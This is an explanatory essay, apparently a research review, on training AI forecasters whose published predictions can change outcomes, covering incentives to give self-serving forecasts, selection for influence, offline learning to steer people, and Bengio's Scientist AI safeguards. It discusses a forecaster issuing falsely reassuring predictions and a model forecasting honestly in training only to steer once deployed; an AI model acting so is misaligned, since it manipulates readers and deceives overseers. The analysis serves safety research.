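The choice of learning algorithm matters more if trainers score live answers that people have already read. Ordinary supervised learning calculates how the score would have changed if the answer had been different but the outcome had stayed the same, which again leaves out the right-hand term. A policy-gradient method samples various answers and reinforces those that scored well, so its updates also reflect how publishing the answers affected the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a method would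 move toward the performatively optimal forecast. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, although comparing several answers against one shared outcome cancels part of the effect.

Withholding an answer doesn't always prevent the model from influencing the recorded outcome. In *underspecification of oracle ai*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators who don't get an answer to rephrase the question. If the draw withholds the answer to "Will the bank fail?" and people then read the answer to "Will depositors lose money?", the outcome used for training already reflects the model's influence.

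The simplest protection is to give the next version the published forecasts as an input. It can then learn that the event happens 39% of the time after a published forecast of 30%, rather than that the event's probability is 39% whatever the forecast.

### Picking the version with the best public record

Influence can return even if no update uses a published answer. Suppose a company has two finished versions of its bank-run forecaster. One learned the correct probability of a run in a world without forecasts, 10%, while the other has a flaw that makes it answer 0%.

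| Version | Expected Brier score on withheld questions | Expected Brier score after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 10% | 0.090 | 0.146 |
| Answers 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A lower score is better, so the accurate version wins a test on withheld questions, but the flawed version wins a public trial because its false reassurance keeps depositors calm. If the company keeps the version with the better public record and builds the next generation from it, the company is selecting for influence, even though training never rewarded it.

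Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, years before anyone trained large language models to forecast. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

They revealed it with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains only on its immediate score, but selection can favor learners whose earlier behavior made the current task easier.

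In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. The intended answer was zero for both. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero in the next round. Such an answer added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removed a larger error in the next. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with a large population.

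The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The learners trained only on the current round's reward, so they should have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals between selections.

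Even without selection, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too counted only the current reward. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, when the reward was 0, and most of its refusals followed refusals, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as refusing. A learner can apparently pick up the benefits of its past influence by wrongly attributing them to its current action.

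Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed what users liked and which users stayed. Selecting recommenders by accuracy, through population-based training, made them accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training.

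As a remedy, they moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner did to its surroundings benefited the next occupant. This brought behavior in the two small tests almost back to normal, though in one setting with only ten learners, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. The remedy didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

These experiments show that selection can undo a safeguard built into the score. They don't show how strong the effect would be for language models, since the recommender was a single-layer network and its audience was designed to drift. Choosing one of five forecasters once a year is also much weaker selection than replacing a fifth of a population every few steps. Still, the company in the example can easily avoid the danger by comparing its versions on withheld or recorded questions. Krueger and colleagues call hiding incentives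 through offline training "potentially brittle", because people may remove whatever is hiding an incentive without knowing that it was doing so.

### Learning influence from old recordings

A model can also learn from recorded data how to influence people directly. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained programs entirely on recordings of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three ingredients in a pot, wait, plate the soup and deliver it.

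For one experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 long games under the normal rules and another five in which one player secretly earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters. The researchers then trained the program for tasks nobody in the recordings had been trying to do. A soup was worth double in one kitchen if the program's human partner delivered it, and in another if it was made only of tomatoes.

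In the delivery task, the program learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner and then fetch ingredients. In one game that Hong and colleagues show, the partner drops an onion, takes the plate and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of the whole strategy in the recordings, but they did find its parts. Some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down again, and a player might pick up a plate that happened to be close.

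Offline reinforcement learning can join such parts because of the way it values actions:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A situation where the partner has a plate within reach is valuable because in some recordings soup was served soon afterwards. Putting a plate down leads to that situation, so that action becomes valuable too, even if the player who took it in the recording gained nothing.

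Ten people played with the trained programs, in 30 games for each kitchen and method. The program scored better than one that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only the ten best games, and one that had practiced in a simulator.

In another experiment, the program learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then to return to its own work. It also did better with people than the programs Hong and colleagues compared it with. When they replaced the human with a script that always fetched onions, all the programs did about equally well, so the advantage came from changing what the human did. This experiment is weaker evidence that the program invented anything, because one player in each recording had known about the tomato bonus and had a reason to influence the other.

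Nothing the program did in training could affect the recorded players, but it still learned to influence new ones. The recordings showed how people react to what others do, and the training method gave earlier actions credit for later rewards. The influence was intentional and helped the team, and a cooking game is far simpler than a financial market.

A forecaster could learn the same way from a log of old published forecasts. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% on Monday whatever anyone forecasts, but publishing a 0% forecast that day calms depositors overnight and cuts Tuesday's chance from 10% to 5%. Answering 0% on Monday instead of 10% makes that day's expected Brier score worse by 0.010, but improves the best achievable expected score on Tuesday from 0.090 to about 0.048. If trainers reward the total over both days, offline reinforcement learning on the log can teach the forecaster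 to give the false 0% forecast.

Scoring each forecast only against its own outcome removes this reward. AlphaBet does this when it revisits an event on several dates. The Q-learning result suggests also including in the model's input which forecasts people had already read. Otherwise, the model may attribute calm to today's reassuring answer when yesterday's produced it.

### What a model does when its answers start to matter

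The trainers don't know what the model will do once depositors read its forecasts, even if they use only outcomes that no answer could affect, score every forecast separately and choose between versions on withheld questions.

In the bank-run example, a model that has learned to predict the world without its answer would predict 10%. One that chooses an accurate forecast given how readers will react would predict 33%, and one that chooses the forecast with the best score would predict 0%. If no answer can affect the outcome, all three rules give the same forecast, so training scores cannot distinguish them. Rubi and Johannes call a forecaster consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

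They are more hopeful about myopia, which means treating each prediction in isolation. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce this by default, but can't guarantee it. A myopic forecaster wouldn't sacrifice Monday's accuracy for Tuesday's, but it could still answer 0% about the bank run, because that answer improves its score on the same question.

The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that capable models will tend to use their influence. A forecaster trained on fixed data has no chance to manipulate anyone during training, but if it is capable enough, it will infer that people read its predictions once it is in use. Training has also shaped thousands of its smaller choices, such as which evidence to examine and when to stop thinking, to improve its predictions. According to the post, such a system would naturally use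 a new option, such as influence over its readers, for the same purpose. The author offers this as a default assumption and is not confident that it will happen.

A commenter replied that training works against any tendency to shade predictions to make the world easier to predict. Shading makes a prediction worse, so the next update weakens whatever part of the model produced it. With fixed data, shading brings no later benefit to offset the lower accuracy.

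The author answered that a sufficiently capable model would predict honestly throughout training and start steering only afterwards, so training updates would never weaken its tendency to steer. The commenter objected that the same argument could be made for any behavior. A model that forecasts well in training and then shows everyone a picture of a paperclip would also get a perfect training score, but nobody expects training to produce such a model. The commenter added that before a model could reliably tell training from use, it would sometimes guess wrong and try to steer during training, and an update would penalize the attempt. Training would more easily produce a model that doesn't plan to influence the world than one that plans to and hides it.

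The commenter has the better argument about what training encourages. Because the outcomes are fixed, training doesn't reward influence, and early clumsy attempts at it would lower the score. But a model can still have a behavior that training doesn't encourage, particularly if it had that behavior before forecasting training began. Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air had all learned from large amounts of human writing before anyone trained them to forecast. If a model has picked up a goal such as pleasing its readers or preventing bank runs, training it on questions where that goal doesn't affect its answers won't remove the goal.

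### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out these routes together in the design of a forecaster called the Scientist AI. They start with the training data. If an article claims that a bank is safe, the data set records that a certain source made the claim on a certain date, and the model must estimate separately whether the claim is true. They want the model to explain what people write instead of imitating them, since a model that imitates people may also adopt their goals.

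The data set stays fixed during training, and comparisons between versions must use it rather than results after release. If people later observe the effects of a published prediction, that observation can enter training only as part of a larger data set for a later run. The model may reason about chains of events that include its own published predictions, but no learning signal may pass back through those predictions, as with the stop-gradient described above.

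Allowing later observations in the next training run makes the drift from 30% to 43% possible. Training the model on what-if questions about its own published forecasts reduces this risk, provided the new records include which forecast people had read.

These rules forbid any explicit reward for consequences. Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical condition, consequence-invariance, meant to express having no preference between futures. It considers ways of relabeling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and swap each future with one that the model's prior treats as equally likely. A consequence-invariant forecaster gives the same answer to the original question and the relabeled one. An ideal Bayesian forecaster has this property, but a real one will make lopsided errors, so the condition applies to the training process, which has to treat a forecaster and its relabeled counterpart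 alike.

They illustrate it with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a forecaster could drive the marker towards +10 using only accurate forecasts, by saying 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

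Now swap left and right throughout the future. The prior assumptions favor neither direction, so a consequence-invariant forecaster must treat the two sides as mirror images. If b(z) is the forecast's deviation from 50% at position z, the condition requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

A consequence-invariant forecaster must give exactly 50% at zero, and if it gives 75% at −5, it must give 25% at +5. The strategy of driving the marker to +10 fails this test because it gives 75% at both −5 and +5, so no consequence-invariant forecaster can steer the marker to +10 from both sides.

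The forecaster can still steer the marker to zero. Saying 75% on the left of zero and 25% on the right satisfies the equation, because zero is its own mirror image. In one variant, the positions form a circle and the starting point is shifted at random after the forecaster goes into use. All positions are then interchangeable, so the forecaster can't favor any of them. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries exist and whether the model's questions can express them.

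Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but don't analyze how strong the protection would be in practice. Real questions rarely have the symmetry of the number line. Hardly any reasonable prior treats a bank run and a quiet week as equally likely, for example, so it is hard to see which relabeling would protect depositors. The condition defines precisely what it means to have no stake in the outcome, but it helps less with the questions where influence matters most.

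Their main safety result doesn't rely on such symmetries alone. It concerns forecasters that would raise the odds of some specified harm above a limit even though a safety filter, which uses the forecaster's own risk estimates, checks every answer before release. The probability that training produces such a dangerous forecaster is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous forecasters among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous forecaster is at most one in a million.

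The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous forecasters, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the filter wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of forecasters made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

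Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a trained network's mistakes often have a common cause. One error, such as treating a certain manipulative tone as harmless, could make the filter wrong about all 10,000 replies. If 1% of forecasters made that error, R would be at least 1%. They do note that dangerous forecasters could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. This is the weakest point of their argument, and it also limits their answer to the worry about hidden goals. They reply that a model with such a goal would still need a rare pattern of errors to get past the filter, which is reassuring only if the pattern is in fact rare.

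The argument also assumes that even an ideal forecaster would be safe behind the filter, although many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or interactions between several such forecasters.

So far the Scientist AI is only a design. Bengio and colleagues say what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. The researchers propose training many forecasters from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. This search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it wouldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

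Their forecaster would also not start from a pretrained language model, whereas the forecasting systems that look most promising today do. They suggest that fine-tuning a language model with their data format and objective could provide evidence about whether the approach is safer and more accurate, but report no such experiment.

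## What each design costs in data, time and withheld answers

All three designs stop an answer from changing its own outcome within an episode, so the choice between them often depends on how much data and time each one needs and how many answers it withholds. Training on past events uses up a limited stock of events the model doesn't know about. Live training gets new events every day, but the trainers have to wait for the outcomes. Once people rely on the forecaster, live training also means withholding some of its answers from them.

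| | Recorded outcomes | Frozen archive | Withheld live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questions per day | As many as the computers can process | Fewer, because every rollout does its own research | As many as settle in time, about 322 in FutureWorld |
| Delay before a score | None | None once the research is finished | A day in FutureWorld, often weeks or months |
| Reuse of an outcome | Usually once per model, for any model that doesn't know the event | The same, but on several forecast dates | Once live, then as a recorded outcome |
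| What users give up | No answers | No answers | No answers before release, every withheld answer afterwards |

### Many scores from one outcome

Trainers can score many forecasts against one past event. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 dated tasks and collected 16 rollouts for each. One pass through the data therefore produces 63,440 scored forecasts, or about 62 per outcome, compared with four per outcome in FutureWorld.

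The extra scores give the model more practice at research and reasoning, but they add no information about how often events happen. Testing has the same limit. AlphaBet's Brier score of 0.626 is an average over 797 forecasts, but those forecasts share only 230 outcomes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.574 to 0.677. Halving it would take about four times as many events, and adding more dates for the same events would help much less.

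Questions with prepared evidence are easier to produce in bulk. To train a model for comparison, Ye and colleagues generated 52,183 questions from articles by five news outlets, about 50 times the number of events they used for AlphaBet.

Research inside each rollout is expensive. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 costs $5.85 per forecast at commercial prices, or $3.90 if it carries a notebook from one date to the next. At $5.85 each, 63,440 rollouts would cost about $370,000. Trainers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid these prices but need the hardware. AlphaBet used 128 H200 graphics processors. Research also takes up much of the time. Over six hours of FABench runs, Wang and colleagues found that tool calls and waiting took up 83% of total forecasting time.

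### What a day of live forecasts yields

FutureWorld asks 500 questions a day. With 35.65% of the outcomes unavailable the next evening, the usable number is

500 × (1 − 0.3565) ≈ 322

With four rollouts per question, the system scores about 1,290 forecasts a day and discards about 710. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes computation and useful training signals. At this rate, the system would take 16 days to collect as many questions as *Future-as-Label* used (5,120), and more than 11 months to match the 110,000 in Turtel and colleagues' earlier system. Looking up the results one evening later, as Han and colleagues do for their benchmark, would raise the daily yield. Each score would arrive a day later, but the system could still start a new batch every evening.

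Discarding late outcomes also changes what the model learns about. Suppose half of the 500 questions are about prices and temperatures, and half are about court rulings and government decisions. If 95% of the outcomes in the first half arrive on time, but only 34% in the second, prices and temperatures make up 74% of the training questions. These percentages are invented, but together they match FutureWorld's overall yield. FutureWorld balances its questions across subject areas before the model answers them, and dropping questions whose outcomes arrive late can undo that balance.

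Training is much slower with longer horizons. If every update has to wait for the outcomes of the previous round, a year allows about 365 rounds of next-day questions but only four of 90-day questions. *Future-as-Label* made 160 updates, which would take about 40 years at four a year.

Trainers can shorten the wait between scores by asking new questions every day. After the first 90 days, scores then arrive daily, which allows about 275 updates in the first year. But each score is for an answer from a 90-day-old version of the model. If a January update changes how the model forecasts, the trainers find out in April whether the change helped. Learning from these old answers also causes off-policy bias, and correcting it requires the same unstable weights used to correct old treatment records.

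It is usually better to store the question with the evidence available on the forecast date. Once the outcome is known, the current model can answer the stored question, and the trainers can score that answer immediately. But the question now has a recorded outcome, so the trainers have to make sure the model hasn't already learned that outcome.

Another way to avoid the delay is to reward something other than the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on grades from another language model, which assessed its searches, evidence and reasoning without access to the outcomes. The best version's Brier score improved from 0.162 before this training to 0.147 after it on 126 Polymarket questions, and from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark.

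Because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, it can't encourage the model to influence the event, although it can encourage reasoning that merely impresses the grader. Chai and colleagues defend their approach by checking 150 rollouts from leading models. Rollouts with process errors predicted the outcome about as well as those without, and they conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning quality. The result could also mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much for accuracy. It is hard to tell because the 150 rollouts covered only 30 questions.

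### Withholding a share of the answers

Once people use a forecaster, its operators can hide only some of the answers. If they hide a random share e, then N questions give them

e · N

scores. Suppose they want to check the forecasts of 10%, by measuring how often the events actually happen. By the formula used for the surgical patients, a standard error of one percentage point at a frequency of 10% takes

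n = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900

scored questions. If they withhold 1% of the answers, users have to ask 90,000 questions that the model answers with 10%. If a third of the outcomes are missing, as in FutureWorld, it takes about 140,000. A standard error of half a point would take four times as many again.

The withholding rate doesn't change how many answers users lose in total. Withholding 900 answers takes 90,000 questions at a rate of 1% and 9,000 at 10%, so a higher rate gets the result sooner. A low rate makes sense mainly if users couldn't tolerate frequent gaps, or if the operators want a check that runs all the time.

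Before release, nobody depends on the answers, so the trainers can withhold all of them and need only 900 scored questions instead of 90,000. The drawbacks of partial withholding arise only once a system is in use, which is a good reason to do as much live testing as possible before people start to rely on a forecaster.

### The best size for a holdout group

A hospital that retrains a risk score has to decide how many patients should go without it. A small holdout group gives the next score too little data, while a large one leaves many patients without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

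ℓ(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

N is the number of patients and n is the number in the holdout group. k₁ is the average cost of a patient in that group, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n people. "Cost" can mean money, deaths or cases of an illness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a single best holdout size if k₁ does not depend on n, k₂ falls by less and less as n grows, and a score trained on enough people is better than none.

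In an invented case with 10,000 people, the average loss per person is k₁ = 1 in a holdout group of n people and k₂(n) = 0.6 + 4/√n for everyone else. With a holdout group of 100, the loss per person is 1 in both groups, so the score is useless and the total loss is 10,000. The total is lowest, at about 7,478, when the holdout group has about 1,490 people. At that size, moving one more person into the holdout group raises that person's loss by about 0.30, and the slightly better score lowers the combined loss of the other 8,510 people by about the same amount.

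The size of the holdout group doesn't have to be exact, but it is safer to choose too many people than too few, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend. Holding out 1,000 people too many raises the total to about 7,598, while holding out 1,000 too few raises it to about 7,914. In a population of a million with the same costs, the best holdout group is about 29,800 people, or 3% instead of 15%, so each person is much less likely to have to go without the score.

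In the pre-eclampsia example, the population has 80,000 pregnancies a year and gets a new score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk. The best holdout size is 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438, and the expected number of cases over the five years is 8,172. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The second holdout is about 3,000 women larger, but the expected totals differ by only eight cases, so the exact size hardly matters within that range.

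These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve. The case counts also seem to contain a mistake. Aspirin lowers the risk to about 63% of its untreated level, but the published formula multiplies the treated women's risk by 0.37, which is the share that aspirin removes. The mistake should affect the best size much less than it affects the case counts, because it exaggerates the value of having a score and the value of improving it by the same factor.

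Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues train each new score only on its own holdout group. They note that combining data from successive rounds could reduce the number of people needed. Similarly, a language model that has already learned most of what it needs from recorded questions should need fewer withheld answers, since each additional one improves it less.

### Archives go out of date

Training a model in an archive doesn't require withholding answers from users, but somebody has to build the archive first. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues processed 15 months of a public news crawl. About 26.5 million articles passed their checks for language and text quality. The researchers then removed 7.7 million of these, mostly because of repeated headlines.

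Ye and colleagues lost an even larger share of their events. They kept 1,338 of 13,671 candidate training events and only 230 of 13,920 candidate test events. The largest cut removed markets with too little trading, which left 1,965 of the 9,051 training events and 423 of the 7,590 test events remaining at that stage. They needed active markets so that prices would reflect what traders believed. A trainer who needs only the outcomes could drop this requirement and keep many more events, though some would be obscure.

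Screening the live web is cheap by comparison. In FABench, the language model that checked pages for information from after the forecast date cost about $1,200 across all runs. Wang and colleagues kept this low by storing each decision, so the system reviews a page only once per forecast date, however many models retrieve it. All 287 questions share one forecast date, whereas training on thousands of questions with many different dates would reuse stored decisions less often and cost more.

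Wang and colleagues point out that a set of questions expires once models are trained past its forecast date, since they may then remember the outcomes. New questions are therefore needed as models are updated. Forecast-Dojo's training events run from June 2025 to February 2026. AlphaBet's base model came out in late July 2025, so Ye and colleagues could use only 1,028 of the 1,338 events. With GPT-5.6 Sol, whose knowledge cutoff is February 16, 2026, less than two weeks of the training period would be usable. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cutoff in June 2026, after even the test events had ended.

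New questions solve this only after a wait, because their events also have to settle. Suppose a model's training data end on June 30 and its trainers start work on December 1, 154 days later. For questions with a 90-day horizon, they can use only forecast dates from the first 64 days, up to early September, because later questions have no outcome yet. The same limit applies to recorded questions with prepared evidence. Trainers can get a longer period by starting from an older model, as AlphaBet did, but newer models may already outperform it.

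How an archive is built affects how quickly its owners can replace expired questions. The earlier benchmark BTF-2 uses pages crawled separately for each question while it was still open, so anyone who wants a new set of questions has to plan it before the events happen. FABench uses a general news crawl, so Wang and colleagues can pick any past date the crawl covers and write questions for it. They still have to avoid choosing or wording those questions in light of the outcomes.

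### A combined schedule

None of the systems described so far uses all three designs, but what the designs require suggests an order for using them. Training can start with one pass, in date order, through about 10,000 recorded questions with prepared evidence. This is the least demanding way to get many different outcomes, and most of AlphaBet's improvement came from stating better probabilities rather than finding better articles.

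The model then needs practice at research, because training on prepared evidence can make it search less. A smaller number of events in an archive, perhaps 1,000 with several forecast dates each, is enough to match AlphaBet. These events should differ from the recorded ones, or the model may remember their outcomes. Each rollout costs more at this stage, so the money is better spent on a model that already gives reasonable probabilities.

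The withheld live questions are mainly a check on the trained model. Trainers should pose questions with a 90-day horizon on the first day of training, using the untrained model's forecasts as a baseline, and again as soon as the trained model is ready. Next-day questions can wait until the end of training. At FutureWorld's rate, three days of them give about 965 scores. If the model does clearly worse on the live questions than on recorded questions of the same kind and horizon, the trainers should look for leakage in the recorded questions or a change in the world since the period they cover.

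After release, the operators can keep withholding 1% of the answers to questions where a missing answer does little harm. With 5,000 such questions a day, they would have 900 scores after 18 days if every outcome arrived on time. That is enough to notice a large drop in accuracy but not to check each probability separately. After each check, they can add its questions and saved evidence to the stock of recorded questions for the next model, provided that model's training data end before the forecast dates.
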